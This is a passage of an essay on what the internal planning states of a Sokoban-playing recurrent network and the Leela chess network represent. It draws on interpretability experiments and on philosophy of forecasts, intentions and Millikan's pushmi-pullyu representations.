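The agent sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level, returning to where it was without touching a box, even though each step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) call this pacing, and argue that the agent learned it during training because it gives the network time to work out its plan before making a push it cannot undo.

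They recorded 13,702 of these cycles on medium-difficulty levels. Most began within the first five steps. On the hard levels, the box probe's F1 score was about 51 at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 at the same point in episodes without one. So the cycles tended to begin when the probe's arrows predicted the agent's behavior poorly. The score then rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and 0.60 elsewhere, while the routes grew by 2.03 squares per step during cycles and 1.37 elsewhere.

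Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. In another test, Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent stand still just before a cycle, for as many steps as the cycle would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the path it had originally taken after the cycle for 30 steps or more. The agent therefore gained little from walking in cycles that it could not have gained by waiting.

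Researchers also trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for waiting shrank, the agents waited more and paced less, while the total number of steps spent waiting or pacing stayed about the same. This is good evidence that training rewards the extra time, though the pacing that remained suggests that some of it is accidental. A probe for whether the agent was currently pacing scored only 31 out of 100, so there is little sign that the network represents pacing itself.

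The extra time mainly prevents early mistakes. In levels that the agent solved only after waiting, it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it did not wait.

### Path channels

A probe combines many numbers, which makes it hard to tell which ones the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) therefore examined all 96 channels of the network they had trained earlier and found that many can be read without a probe. Twenty channels are each active on the squares from which a box will move in one particular direction. Another ten do the same for the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. These 59 are the path channels. If a box's route goes down two squares and then right two squares, a "box down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "box right" channel on the next two.

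Of the other 37 channels, eight mostly mark targets, eight hold the agent's next action, and 21 have no clear meaning. Some path channels hold moves further in the future than others. Erasing what the path channels store between steps does far more damage than erasing what the other channels store.

The network has to turn these routes into a single action. An agent pushes a box by standing behind it, so the agent's path channels copy the box's route, shifted by one square. They also compute a path from the agent to the box. Four channels, one for each direction, then pick out the move at the agent's square. Another four spread that move across the whole board, and the small network at the end takes the result as input.

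### How a route grows

The routes come from the network's kernels, which are small tables of weights that compute the new number on each square from the old numbers around it. If *h*(*x*, *y*) is a channel's activity in column *x* and row *y*, a three-by-three kernel *K* adds

Σ *K*(*i*, *j*) · *h*(*x* + *i*, *y* + *j*), with *i* and *j* each running over −1, 0 and 1

to the square at (*x*, *y*). The same table applies to every square of the board.

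Taufeeque and colleagues found kernels that extend routes in a straight line. In an idealised version for "box right", the only large weight is *K*(−1, 0), for the neighbour on the left. If a square has a right arrow, the next square to the right gains one, and the route grows forwards from the box. A second type has its large weight on the opposite side, so the route grows backwards from the target. A third type produces turns by carrying activity from one direction's channel to another's. The turning kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so routes tend to continue straight until something stops them.

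The weights that process the picture of the board start the routes by placing activity on a few squares beside each box, leading away from it, and beside each target, leading towards it. The network stops a route from running past its target or into a wall by adding negative values there, which cancel the activity that the kernels would otherwise produce.

A single kernel can extend a route by only one square each time it is applied, but the network applies kernels in three layers, three times per step. On a large 20-by-20 board, routes extended seven to ten squares from both the box and the target within the first four steps.

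### One box and two routes

Taufeeque and colleagues made a board that shows these parts working together. The board has a box, with a target below and to the right of the box. The box can go down then right, or right then down, and both routes are equally good.

By the second of the network's three runs at the first step, parts of both routes are visible. The picture of the board has activated "box down" and "box right" on the box's square at similar strengths, and other activity leads into the target from both sides. Over the next few runs, the straight kernels lengthen these pieces and the turning kernels extend them around the corners. The network now holds two routes for the box, which can follow only one of them.

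The choice happens on the box's square. Each of the channels for moves in the near future strengthens itself and weakens the channels for other directions on the same square. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a winner-takes-all mechanism. After full training, the average weight is about 0.5 from a direction to itself, and about −0.2 from one direction to another. Suppose that "down" stands at 0.6 and "right" at 0.5. Leaving out all other influences, one round gives

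down: 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20

right: 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.13

Both numbers have shrunk because this calculation leaves out the input that sustains them, but the lead of "down" over "right" has grown from 20% to about 54%. Repeating the process soon eliminates the weaker direction. On the real board, the two routes were equally good, and "down" won because it strengthens itself slightly more than "right" does. The network settled on "down" at the box's square in its sixth run, the last before it output its second move. The kernels then carried the result along the rest of the route by about the eighth run.

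To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues set the connections between the "down" and "right" channels to zero on a board with two equally good routes. Both routes then stayed active.

The network usually finds the shorter route because that route takes fewer rounds to connect the box to the target, not because the mechanism compares lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes already in its activity, one 13 squares long and the other seven. When both had two squares left, the longer route reached the target with stronger activity and won. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, the shorter won. A route's strength in these channels is therefore a poor guide to how good the route is.

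### Removing routes that fail

Negative values at walls also help the network abandon a route. On the 20-by-20 board, a route growing backwards from the target came to a fork, where it could continue straight up or turn. The straight kernels are stronger, so the route went up, turned later, and ran into a wall. The strongly negative value at the wall then spread back along the route through the kernels that extend routes forwards from boxes. This weakened the activity at the fork until the other branch could take over, and that branch met the route coming from the box.

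Taufeeque and colleagues changed the negative values near the wall to positive ones and repeated the run. The network no longer dropped the route, but extended it straight through the wall.

The researchers then searched 512 levels for cases where a route's activity on a square fell by more than half in one step after activity on a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the fall in 85.1% of cases in the channels for more distant moves, but in only 48.9% in the channels for moves about to happen. The lower figure is only weak evidence against the explanation, because competition between directions also produces negative values in those channels.

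### Editing the channels directly

If the path channels are what the network uses, editing them should work better than editing along the weights of a probe. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on 10,000 steps. They used the more generous measure from their earlier study, which counts an edit as successful if it can produce any alternative action.

| What they edited | Edits that worked |
|---|---|
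| Next action, spread over the board | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Earlier probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Earlier probe for the agent | 20.7% |

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the earlier probes had found a predictive representation, not a causal one. A probe gives weight to any channel that helps it predict, including channels that merely vary along with the ones the network uses, so an edit based on the probe changes some channels that have no effect. The results support this conclusion well for the agent, where the success rate more than doubled. For boxes, the improvement from 82.5% to 86.3% is small and the margins of error overlap, so the old probe was already close to what the network uses.

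The near-perfect scores for the next-action channels are less informative about planning, because those channels hold only the move the agent is about to make and feed almost directly into the output.

### Part of a model of the game

A transition model is a rule that takes a position and an action and gives the next position. The DRC's kernels do part of this, although nobody built a transition model into the network. When a box moves right, it arrives on the next square to the right, and the "box right" kernel shifts activity by exactly that amount. The negative values at walls rule out illegal pushes. The turning kernels let the box leave its new square in a different direction. By applying these kernels repeatedly, the network computes where a box would be after a series of pushes, before any of them is made.

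If the kernels do this, strengthening them should help on boards where routes are too long for the network. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this on zigzag levels. The agent could originally solve these only up to 15 by 15, because activity faded along the route. When they multiplied the weights that carry activity forward by 1.2, it could solve levels up to 25 by 25. When they used a factor of 1.4 on a 40 by 40 board, the network got stuck on a wrong route and activity elsewhere became chaotic.

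Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. But the account is incomplete even for the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied most closely. It doesn't explain how the agent decides when to leave one box and go to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change the chosen route for no apparent reason. The kernels also supply only part of a transition model, because they track just the position of the moving box, while a full model would give the whole board after each push.

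The kernels are the same on every board and can be checked against the rules of Sokoban. A kernel that represented each push as moving a box two squares would be incorrect. It is harder to say what would make an arrow on a particular board wrong, because the arrow helps determine what the agent does and therefore whether the box goes that way.

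## The view that these states are forecasts, with truth conditions

On the forecast view, the arrows in the Sokoban network and the state on h4 in the chess network are claims about what will happen, and they can be true or false. An arrow can be a forecast of a push even if it helps to cause that push. Similarly, someone who says she will be home by six has made a claim that may turn out false, even though she decides when to leave.

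### The case for forecasts

Bush and colleagues labelled each square by what the agent later did there. They call the properties their probes detect "predictions of future behavior". The arrows match later pushes well, even dozens of steps ahead.

Other parts of the network use the arrows in ways that work only if the arrows are right. This supports the forecast view better than a good match between the arrows and what happens, which is not enough because anything that controls an outcome tends to predict it. The dial on a thermostat, for example, predicts a room's temperature quite well, but nobody would call it a forecast.

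One part of the Sokoban network estimates how well the game will go. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) think the network probably computes this estimate by counting the active squares in the path channels. The agent loses 0.1 points for each step, and gains 1 for each box on a target and 10 for finishing the level. With four boxes to place and 30 steps to go, it should expect 4 + 10 − 3 = 11 points, leaving out any discount for delay. If the level will actually take 50 steps, the correct figure is 9, so an estimate based on a 30-step route would be two points too high. The estimate has to be accurate, but it does not itself move the boxes, so counting squares helps only if the boxes and the agent will follow those routes.

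The corridor levels are a better-tested example. Adding an arrow for the agent walking in often led the network to reroute the first box. Rerouting the box is worthwhile only if the agent will later walk through the entrance.

In chess, the best evidence comes from the opponent's moves. Cruz found that probes could also read the squares of these moves, the second and the fourth. Leela cannot make Black's moves, so a state that corresponds to the pawn's capture can hardly be an instruction to capture, and any content it has about the future must be descriptive. But patching those squares had little direct effect, so it is unclear how much the network uses this information. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this may be because hiding Black's best reply would not make White's first move look any worse.

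### Three candidate truth conditions

If the state on h4 is a forecast, what would make it true? There are at least three possibilities:

- The plain forecast: the rook will move to h4 on the third move.
- The conditional forecast: if the knight moves to g6 and the pawn captures it, the rook will move to h4, or that will be White's best move.
- The winning-line claim: White now has a winning line that runs through h4.

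The last of these is about the present position, although it mentions moves that nobody has made. It also needs a strict reading. In most positions White could win if Black played badly enough, so "winning" has to mean that White can win whatever Black does. For a checkmate on the third move, this requires

there is a first move *m*₁ such that, for every reply *m*₂, there is a third move *m*₃ that gives checkmate.

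The conditional forecast leaves out "for every reply". It takes one first move and one reply, and concerns only what comes after them.

In the knight puzzle, all three are true if the game follows the main line. If Black resigns after the knight move, the plain forecast is false, because the rook never moves. The other two are still true. Anyone could set up the position after the capture and confirm that the rook gives checkmate.

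We can separate the conditional forecast from the winning-line claim only if Black has a choice. Suppose Black also had a bishop that could capture the knight on g6. If the bishop captures, the pawn stays where it is and the rook cannot give checkmate on h4. White may have another way to win, or may just have lost a knight.

| What happens after the knight move | Plain forecast | Conditional forecast | Winning-line claim |
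|---|---|---|---|
| The pawn captures and the rook gives checkmate | True | True | True |
| Black resigns | False | True | True |
| The bishop captures and White can win another way | False | True | True |
| The bishop captures and White has no win | False | True | False |

In the last row, the knight move is a trap that works only against a careless opponent. It is still true that the rook would give checkmate if the pawn captured, but a good player would not rely on it.

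Cruz's positions with two promising first moves also count against the plain forecast. Leela holds information about the third move of each line, but only one line can happen, so at least one of two plain forecasts would always be false, while two conditional forecasts can both be true. A defender of the plain forecast could remove the contradiction by saying that each state carries a degree of confidence, like a 40% chance of rain, but this does not explain why the network would do better by estimating which moves will occur than by working out what would follow from each.

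In Sokoban, the differences are smaller because there is no opponent. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) describe the path channels conditionally: when a box is on the square, the agent will push it in the channel's direction. This differs from the plain forecast only for squares that no box will reach.

In Sokoban, too, the move an agent will make can differ from the best move. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a Q function, which estimates the total reward expected from taking a given action in a given situation. If the comparison were exact, an arrow would mean that a push is good, not that it will happen. But when the researchers made the agent take the longer of two routes, the winning arrows matched the route it took rather than the better one.

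### Applying Millikan's criterion

Millikan would choose between the candidates by asking what must hold for the consumer of the state to do its job in the normal way. In the chess example, the consumer is the part of the network that scores the knight move, using information that L12H12 and other heads bring from h4. Leela's developers trained this network to match the results of searches run by an earlier Leela model. The scoring therefore does its job when it gives the knight move a high probability in positions where a search would favour that move.

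For information from h4 to help with this by design and not by luck, the rook move has to be strong after the capture, but it doesn't have to be played. If the opponent resigns first, the choice was still good and not lucky, because a search from the present position explores the capture and the checkmate whether or not they later occur. Millikan's criterion therefore rules out the plain forecast in chess. It also favours "would be best" over "Leela would play it", since a strong reply is useful to the scoring even if Leela would later overlook it.

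Deciding between the conditional forecast and the winning-line claim is harder. If Black can capture with the bishop and escape, the conditional forecast is true, but raising the knight's probability is a mistake. The scoring therefore also depends on Black having no better reply. The network could represent this condition as part of the content of the state on h4, or elsewhere.

A well-known objection to Millikan concerns the same problem. When a frog sees a fly and snaps at it, the frog gets fed only if the fly is not infected and no crow is waiting nearby. It would be odd if the frog's visual state represented those conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that a state can have such specific content only if the mechanism that produces it is sensitive to those details, and the frog's visual system is not.

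This reply suggests an experiment in which researchers add the bishop and see whether the activity on h4 changes before the network settles on a move. A change would support the winning-line claim, and no change would support the conditional forecast. Existing results slightly favour the conditional forecast. Cruz found that L12H12 moves information from the third move's square to the first move's even in some puzzles where Leela does not choose the main line. The transfer therefore doesn't depend on the network having settled on that line, as one would expect if h4 supplies one part of a calculation and other squares supply the rest. However, the main line was winning in those puzzles, so the winning-line claim would also have been true.

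The criterion gives a different result in the Sokoban network, where the estimate of future reward and the rerouting of the first box both depend on what the agent will actually do. The winning-line reading also fits badly with the board where a box has two equally good routes. Both routes lead to the target, so arrows along both would be true, and suppressing one set would not improve accuracy. On the plain reading, one set must be false, and the winner-takes-all mechanism removes it.

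Bush and colleagues also tested the network on levels with no agent. The probes still found plans for the boxes, though nothing on the board could push them. Read as forecasts, those plans were false. This doesn't count against the forecast view, because the network had trained on levels that contained an agent, and Millikan expects representations to fail when the usual conditions are missing.

Success semantics uses a similar test but does not appeal to a state's history. In 1927, Frank Ramsey suggested that a chicken believes a kind of caterpillar to be poisonous if it acts in ways that are useful exactly when the caterpillars are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed the idea into a theory in which a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that acting on the belief will fulfil the desire behind the action. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, argues that the theory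 has unsolved problems even after later revisions. It is especially hard to apply where belief and desire are not separate states. A belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can combine with a wish to stay dry or a wish to lend a neighbour an umbrella, and the resulting actions both need the umbrella to be there. Researchers have not found a separate state in Leela for wanting to win, which they could replace with another aim while keeping the state on h4. With only one aim and one action to consider, the condition that guarantees the knight move's success is that the move wins, which does not involve the rook or h4.

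### Is there anything yet for a forecast to be true of?

The state on h4 appears before anyone has made the rook move, so it may seem that nothing exists to make the state true. Aristotle raised this problem with the example of a sea battle that may or may not take place tomorrow. If it is already a fact that the battle will happen, nobody seems able to prevent it, but if it is not yet a fact, it is hard to see how a sentence predicting the battle could be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* uses its title term for sentences about future events that can occur or not occur.

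MacFarlane, in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*, describes two conflicting intuitions. Suppose Jake says there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and both outcomes are really possible. Nothing about the present favours one over the other, so his statement seems neither true nor false. But if the battle takes place the next day, Sally can then reasonably tell him that what he said was true.

One standard theory, due to Richmond Thomason, counts a statement as true if it is true in every possible future, false if it is false in every one, and neither otherwise. This respects the first intuition but makes Sally wrong. Another approach supposes that one possible future is already marked as the actual one, as if by a "thin red line" that nobody can see. Sally is then right, but MacFarlane objects that the other futures would no longer be real possibilities. His solution is to let the truth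 of a statement depend on when someone assesses it. Jake's statement is neither true nor false when assessed today, but when assessed tomorrow it is true if there is a battle and false if there is peace.

Philosophers still disagree about this. Besson and Hattiangadi (2019), in *Vindication and Self-Refutation*, argue that MacFarlane's position refutes itself. *Sea Battle Semantics* proposes instead that standard semantics can accommodate both intuitions if it allows some statements to lack a truth value. Iacona and Iaquinto (2023), in *Postsemantic Peirceanism*, defend a version of the view that all future contingents are false. That view would be the worst for plain forecasts, since a forecast would have been false when the network made it even if the predicted event later happened.

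The rules of a game avoid most of the problem. It follows from the rules of chess and the arrangement of the pieces that the rook gives checkmate on h4 after the pawn captures. This holds in every possible future in which the pawn captures, so the conditional forecast is true now, even by Thomason's strict standard. The winning-line claim is also settled now, because the rules of chess end every game and so each position has a definite result with best play, even if nobody can calculate it.

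Conditional claims about what a player would do can depend on the player as well as the rules. Leela's weights fix its probabilities for every position, so if it always plays its most probable move, there is already a fact about what it would do after the capture. The rules do not determine whether a human opponent with two legal captures would choose the pawn or the bishop, so a forecast of that choice raises the same question as Aristotle's sea battle, which is whether a forecast can be true or false before the event.

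In Sokoban, even the plain forecast can have a truth value from the start. MacFarlane, in *Why Future Contingents Are Not All False*, calls a situation indeterministic if more than one complete history fits both its past and the laws of nature. If the network always takes its most probable action, a Sokoban level has only one continuation. It is already settled whether the network will push a box left off a certain square, although an observer may have to wait 50 steps to find out.

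### Forecasts that help to make themselves true

A second objection to calling the arrows in the Sokoban network forecasts is that they help to cause the pushes they correspond to. If a forecast always brought about what it forecast, it could never be wrong, and by Millikan's standard a state that cannot be wrong has no content.

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about intentions. Paul Grice held that to intend an action is to will it and to believe that, as a result, one will do it. Clark's *Intentions, Intending, and Belief* discusses this as a "weak" form of cognitivism, in which intending involves a belief but is not identical to it. David Velleman identifies the intention with the belief. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that, on his account, an intention is an expectation that brings about its own fulfilment and that the person holds out of a desire for that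 fulfilment. The desire matters because an insomniac who expects to lie awake may stay awake because of that expectation, without intending to.

Others deny that intention requires belief. Schwenkler, in *Intention as Belief*, recounts Michael Bratman's example of a person who intends to stop at a bookstore on the way home but does not believe that she will. If Bratman is right, a state could guide an agent along a route without being a forecast that the agent will take it.

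Velleman's account provides a reply to the objection. Holton explains in *Free Will XV* that, for Velleman, the intention "I will do this" is true if and only if the person does it. A belief can contribute to its own truth and still turn out false, as when someone who expects to get up at six sleeps through the alarm. The arrows can also turn out false. Edits to the arrow under a box often left the push unchanged. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also report that when they stopped imposing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it, so the arrows they had imposed for later steps were false.

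The objection is weak in chess. Leela computes everything from scratch on each turn, so the state on h4 can make the rook move more likely only by making the knight move more likely. The state does not affect whether the rook move would give checkmate.

It is harder to say what the Sokoban forecasts are based on. Holton points out that a person may be able to make either of two incompatible self-fulfilling claims and be right whichever one she makes. The board with two equally good routes is an example. If "right" had won there instead of "down", the arrows for that route would have been just as accurate, and nothing about the level made one a better forecast than the other.

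In *Intending is Believing*, Marušić and Schwenkler accept this feature in the human case. They argue that an intention is a belief based on practical reasoning (reasoning about what to do). The arrows have a comparable basis, since the network forms them by tracing routes to targets, not by observing where the agent usually goes. But if the network forecasts that the box will go down because going down gets it to the target, the same fact is equally a reason to push it down.

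## The view that these states are instructions, with satisfaction conditions

On the instruction view, an arrow in the Sokoban network specifies a push for the agent to make. If the agent never makes that push, the instruction is unfulfilled, but the arrow is not false.

### The case for instructions

Researchers can usually change what the agent does by editing a box's path channels. If the channels only recorded what the agent was going to do for other reasons, editing them would make the record wrong but leave the push unchanged.

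The "never" value also supports the view. In levels with a short and a long route, when Bush and colleagues left out the "never" edits on the short route, the edits succeeded less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's route than for the box's. They conclude that avoiding squares marked "never" matters more to the agent's path than to the boxes' routes. A prohibition on crossing a square is a reason to stay off it, which a forecast that nobody will cross it normally is not.

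Another argument for this view concerns what is at fault when a sound plan fails. To run their network on larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) replaced the part that turns its activity into a move with a much simpler readout. On medium-difficulty levels, the readout chose the same action as the original network only 77.9% of the time. Suppose the arrows show a route that would solve the level, but the readout sends the agent the wrong way. Anyone repairing this system would improve the readout rather than change the arrows to match the wrong move, which gives the arrows the same direction of fit as a shopping list. However, a railway timetable isn't badly made because a driver falls asleep either, so this intuition depends on already knowing what the arrows are for.

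Under Millikan's more exact definition, an arrow is directive only if some mechanism uses it, different arrows lead that mechanism to produce different results, and producing those results helps explain why training kept states of this kind. The connections from the path channels to the next action meet the first condition, and the edits are good evidence for the second. Edits to a finished network cannot establish the third, because it concerns the network's history.

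The chess network fits this definition much less well, so the view is far more plausible for Sokoban than for chess. The state on h4 affects the score of the knight move, but it is gone before the rook can move, so it cannot guide anything that moves the rook. It could at most be an instruction to raise the knight move's score, which would not include moving the rook.

### What would satisfy one arrow

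Suppose the "box right" channel is active on an empty square, a box is approaching from the left, and a target lies further to the right. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) read the channel conditionally, so the corresponding instruction is "if a box is here, push it right", which requires nothing until a box arrives. The instruction might then be satisfied when the agent pushes the box, when the box reaches its target, or only when the agent solves the level.

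In real games, some of these conditions can be met while others are not. Bush and colleagues added a wall across a box's planned route after the first step, and the arrows shifted to another route to the same target. The pushes on the blocked route never happened, but the box could still reach its target. In one level that Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) describe, the agent puts a box on a target, removes it, puts a second box there instead, and repeats this indefinitely. The agent makes the pushes and the boxes reach the target, but the agent never solves the level.

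Millikan's definition does not determine which of the conditions applies, because it takes a representation's content as given and explains only what makes it directive. She also allows a state to have several functions in sequence, each helping to bring about a later stage of the same process. An arrow's functions could be to get a box pushed, to get it to a target and to get the level solved.

The rewards are a reason to take one of the later stages as the satisfaction condition, since a push is not rewarded in itself. But if every arrow's satisfaction condition were solving the level, a right arrow and a down arrow would have the same content. Arrows differ in their square and direction, and those differences correspond to different pushes.

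The way the network clears its arrows also suggests that the push is what satisfies the instruction. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found that when the picture shows the agent and box in their new positions, the network adds activity that cancels the arrow for the move just made. The box may still be many squares from its target. If the arrow were an instruction to get the box to the target, the network would be clearing it before it was satisfied.

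Sometimes two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions. The network then holds the later push in a long-term channel, which covers moves roughly 10 to 50 steps ahead. Until the first push happens, its short-term channel suppresses the one for the second direction. The suppression then ends, and the later push passes into its own short-term channel. A list of instructions would be updated in this way, but a forecast of the next push from that square would also need updating at the same moment. This evidence therefore helps to choose between satisfaction conditions but does not favour instructions over forecasts.

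A whole route may have a different satisfaction condition from a single arrow. In one of Bush and colleagues' levels, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, which was the only one that one of the boxes could reach. Over the next two runs through the network, the other box's route switched to a different target. Its old route would also have put it on a target, so the change makes sense only as a step towards solving the level.

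This does not show that each arrow is an instruction to solve the level. An item on a shopping list can be an instruction to buy butter even if the shopper crosses it off after deciding not to bake a cake. An arrow is most naturally read as satisfied by a push, and a complete route as satisfied by a box reaching a target. It is less clear that the routes together are satisfied by solving the level, since the evidence comes from hand-made levels and the agent in the endless loop never resolved its conflict.

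Researchers could test this by imposing different routes that take a box to a target, only some of which leave the level solvable. If the network resisted only the routes that make the level unsolvable, its control over boxes would be sensitive to the whole level. To find out what satisfies a single arrow, they could block a push and see whether its arrow remains until the agent makes that push or disappears once the box reaches the target another way.

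### When no box reaches the square

If no box ever arrives, the agent has neither obeyed nor disobeyed a conditional instruction. The same is true of a notice that reads "if the alarm rings, use the stairs" on a day when the alarm doesn't ring. Counting the instruction as satisfied because nobody broke it would mean that an arrow in a sealed-off corner was satisfied on every board, whatever the agent did.

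The answer depends partly on the neighbouring arrows. If a chain of arrows leads from a box to the square and the agent never pushes the box along it, the earlier instructions are unfulfilled and the last one never applies. Other arrows have no chain leading to them from a box, because the network also extends routes backwards from targets and later abandons some of them, so these arrows may never apply to anything.

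Millikan's discussion of perceived opportunities for action, such as a gap one could walk through, suggests how an arrow can be an instruction even if nobody ever has occasion to follow it. She counts the representation of such an opportunity as directive as well as descriptive, because it serves its function only when someone acts on it. There would be no reason to represent what can be done if this never led anyone to do it, but most of the opportunities, like many of the arrows, can go unused.

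The levels without an agent are also easier to explain on this view. The arrows are instructions with nobody to carry them out, whereas on the forecast view they are false forecasts. In some of those levels the network formed a plan and lost it many steps later. Bush and colleagues could not explain this, and neither view predicts it.

### Plans that settle a question

Michael Bratman's theory of intention explains why an agent would need instructions for later steps. In *Two Faces of Intention*, he denies that intentions can be reduced to desires and beliefs, and emphasises that people often settle on plans in advance. In *Rational Planning Agency*, he says that such plans are partial. They settle practical questions, raise further questions about means, limit the possible answers and guide action.

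Bratman also holds that plans are subject to rational requirements. According to *The Stability of Intentions*, a person must fill in a plan with sub-plans about means, and earlier intentions act as a "filter of admissibility" on later options. *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, adds that, on his account, a person needs a special reason to give up a plan and must be able to carry out all of her plans together.

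*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) applied these ideas to artificial agents. In its design, a major role of plans is to limit how much further reasoning the agent does. The Sokoban agent has a similar need, because its computation before each move is limited and extra steps lower its score.

The competition between directions settles which way a box will go. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) saw what happens when the choice stays unsettled, in a level where the agent had two equally good paths to a box. It took three steps along one, went back to the start and took the other. When they imposed the arrows for either path at the first step, the agent followed that path without turning back. This is a single hand-made level, but in it the arrows settled the agent's choice, as Bratman says a plan should.

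The network also fills in the means of carrying out a plan. A box's route doesn't specify the order in which the agent will move the boxes or how it will walk to each one, but the agent's path channels represent the paths it will walk.

The corridor experiment is the best test of the filter. Bush and colleagues added an arrow for walking into the corridor, and it often ruled out a push that would have made the arrow impossible to follow. The agent that keeps moving two boxes on and off one target shows that the network does not always enforce this kind of consistency.

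The evidence on persistence is mixed. Erasing what the 59 path channels store between steps reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6%, so the agent relies heavily on keeping its plan. This doesn't show whether a network would keep its plan when a better one became available. Bush and colleagues tested that by removing a wall during the game to open a shorter route. The network switched to the new route in three of their five examples and kept the old one in the other two. They suggest that it may treat some routes as complete and stop searching.

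Keeping an adequate plan when a new route opens would fit Bratman's account, since reconsidering takes time. But the agent might also have failed to detect the new route. Varying how much the route saves would help separate these explanations, because an agent that needs a special reason to change its plan should switch more often when the saving is large.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that plans they imposed persisted less. On an almost empty board, the agent followed their arrows for four steps, then took a shorter route as soon as the edits stopped. This is weak evidence against persistence because they edited only the square the box was on at each step, so the rest of the network's activity may still have favoured another route.

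### Where the description comes from

The main objection to the instruction view is that an instruction is useless without information about the situation. An agent can't follow "If a box is here, push it right" without information about where it and the boxes are. Millikan argues that any representation of what to do is useless unless it can combine with representations of facts, and that combining them requires a capacity for practical inference, which means reasoning from goals and facts to an action. A defender of pure instructions therefore has to find both representations of facts and a capacity for practical inference inside the network.

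The network has a good candidate for each at the point where it chooses a move. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) found a channel that marks the agent's square during the first of the three runs in each step. The next-action channels combine this mark with the arrows for the agent's path. If the mark is on a square with a down arrow, the result is "down". This resembles a very small practical inference: from this square, go down; the agent is on this square; so go down.

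The network needs other facts earlier, when it forms the arrows. Some of them come from what Taufeeque and colleagues call "entity" channels, which mostly mark targets, though some also mark boxes or the agent. Their earlier study found that one of these channels is positive on boxes and targets that still have to be matched, and negative on targets that already hold a box. It identified these two groups with F1 scores of about 93 out of 100. The channel changes when a box reaches a target, as a description of progress should. The entity channels and the encoded picture also help stop routes from running past targets.

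The ablation results fit this division of labour. Erasing the stored values of the 37 channels outside the path group reduced the number of levels solved by only 10.5%, while erasing those of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The network can replace a lost description of the board because it receives a new picture at every step, but the picture doesn't show which of two good routes it chose, so it has to store that choice or make it again.

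The kernels carry information about how boxes move, but the same kernels apply to every board, so they cannot specify whether a box is on a particular square. They are like the general knowledge a cook uses to write a recipe. Someone following the recipe also needs to know which ingredients are on the table.

If separate states supply the facts, the arrows only have to direct the agent, not describe the board as well. This supports the instruction view over the view that one state does both. However, the two jobs are not fully divided between channels. The channel that marks the agent's square in the first run also carries the next action "left" in the last run. The channel that identified targets best in the earlier study, with an F1 score of 97.8, appears in the later study's list of channels that combine several directions of movement. A stronger test would edit a target's mark without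 changing the picture. If the mark is a separate description, the routes should move to the false target, and editing the routes should not move the mark.

Even a clean division would not show that the arrows are only instructions. The network's estimate of future reward probably depends on how many squares are active in the path channels. A manager can use a work order to estimate how long a job will take, even if the order is not a forecast, but only by assuming that the workers will follow it. None of the channels that Taufeeque and colleagues labelled represents the matching assumption that the agent will follow its arrows. That assumption might be built into the weights, since the agent nearly always does follow them.

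## The view that they are both at once

An arrow in the Sokoban network helps get a box pushed, and other parts of the network seem to rely on the push happening. The arrow may therefore be both an instruction and a forecast. Millikan argues that some states are both, and calls them pushmi-pullyu representations. Each is a single state with both a truth condition and a satisfaction condition, rather than a separate description and instruction that occur together.

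### The hen's food call

When a hen finds food she makes a particular call, and her chicks come and eat. Suppose evolution has kept the call only because it has this effect. The call is then directive, since its function is to bring the chicks to the food. But coming does them good only if there is food where the hen is, so the call also has a truth condition. Its descriptive content is roughly "there is food here now", and its directive content is "come here now and eat".

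On hearing the call, a cleverer animal might form a belief that there is food near the hen, bring to mind its desire to eat, infer that it should go to the hen, and then go. Millikan assumes that chicks skip these steps. The call leads them straight to wherever the hen has found food, and they have no separate belief about the food that they could keep for some other purpose.

For this reason she considers such states more primitive than a belief paired with a desire. An animal with separate beliefs and desires needs a way to combine them before it can act. An animal must also be more advanced to store facts it has no use for yet, or to have goals it doesn't know how to reach. Millikan expects that evolution began with states that did both jobs and produced the specialised ones later.

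In her theory, a state has content only as part of an attitude, such as believing or wanting, and the attitude depends on how the state is used. A state with two uses can therefore have two contents without having two parts, so there is no reason to expect a path channel to contain separate descriptive and directive halves.

Such a state can lead to action through intermediate steps, as the honeybee dance shows. Bees dance to direct other bees to nectar. There is evidence that a bee following the dance marks the place on an internal map, and that it ignores the dance if it has previously found a large body of water there. Millikan still counts the dance as a pushmi-pullyu representation. She also counts the mark on the map as one if the bee uses it only to fly to the nectar. She thinks it reasonable to extend the label to any state whose only immediate function is to produce another pushmi-pullyu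 representation.

### Perceptions and intentions

Millikan distinguishes states like the hen's call from human intentions. The call resembles perception, because it turns a fact about the surroundings into a suitable action. If *s* is the fact and *f*(*s*) is the action that suits it, the sequence is

*s* → representation → *f*(*s*)

and the representation describes *s* and directs *f*(*s*).

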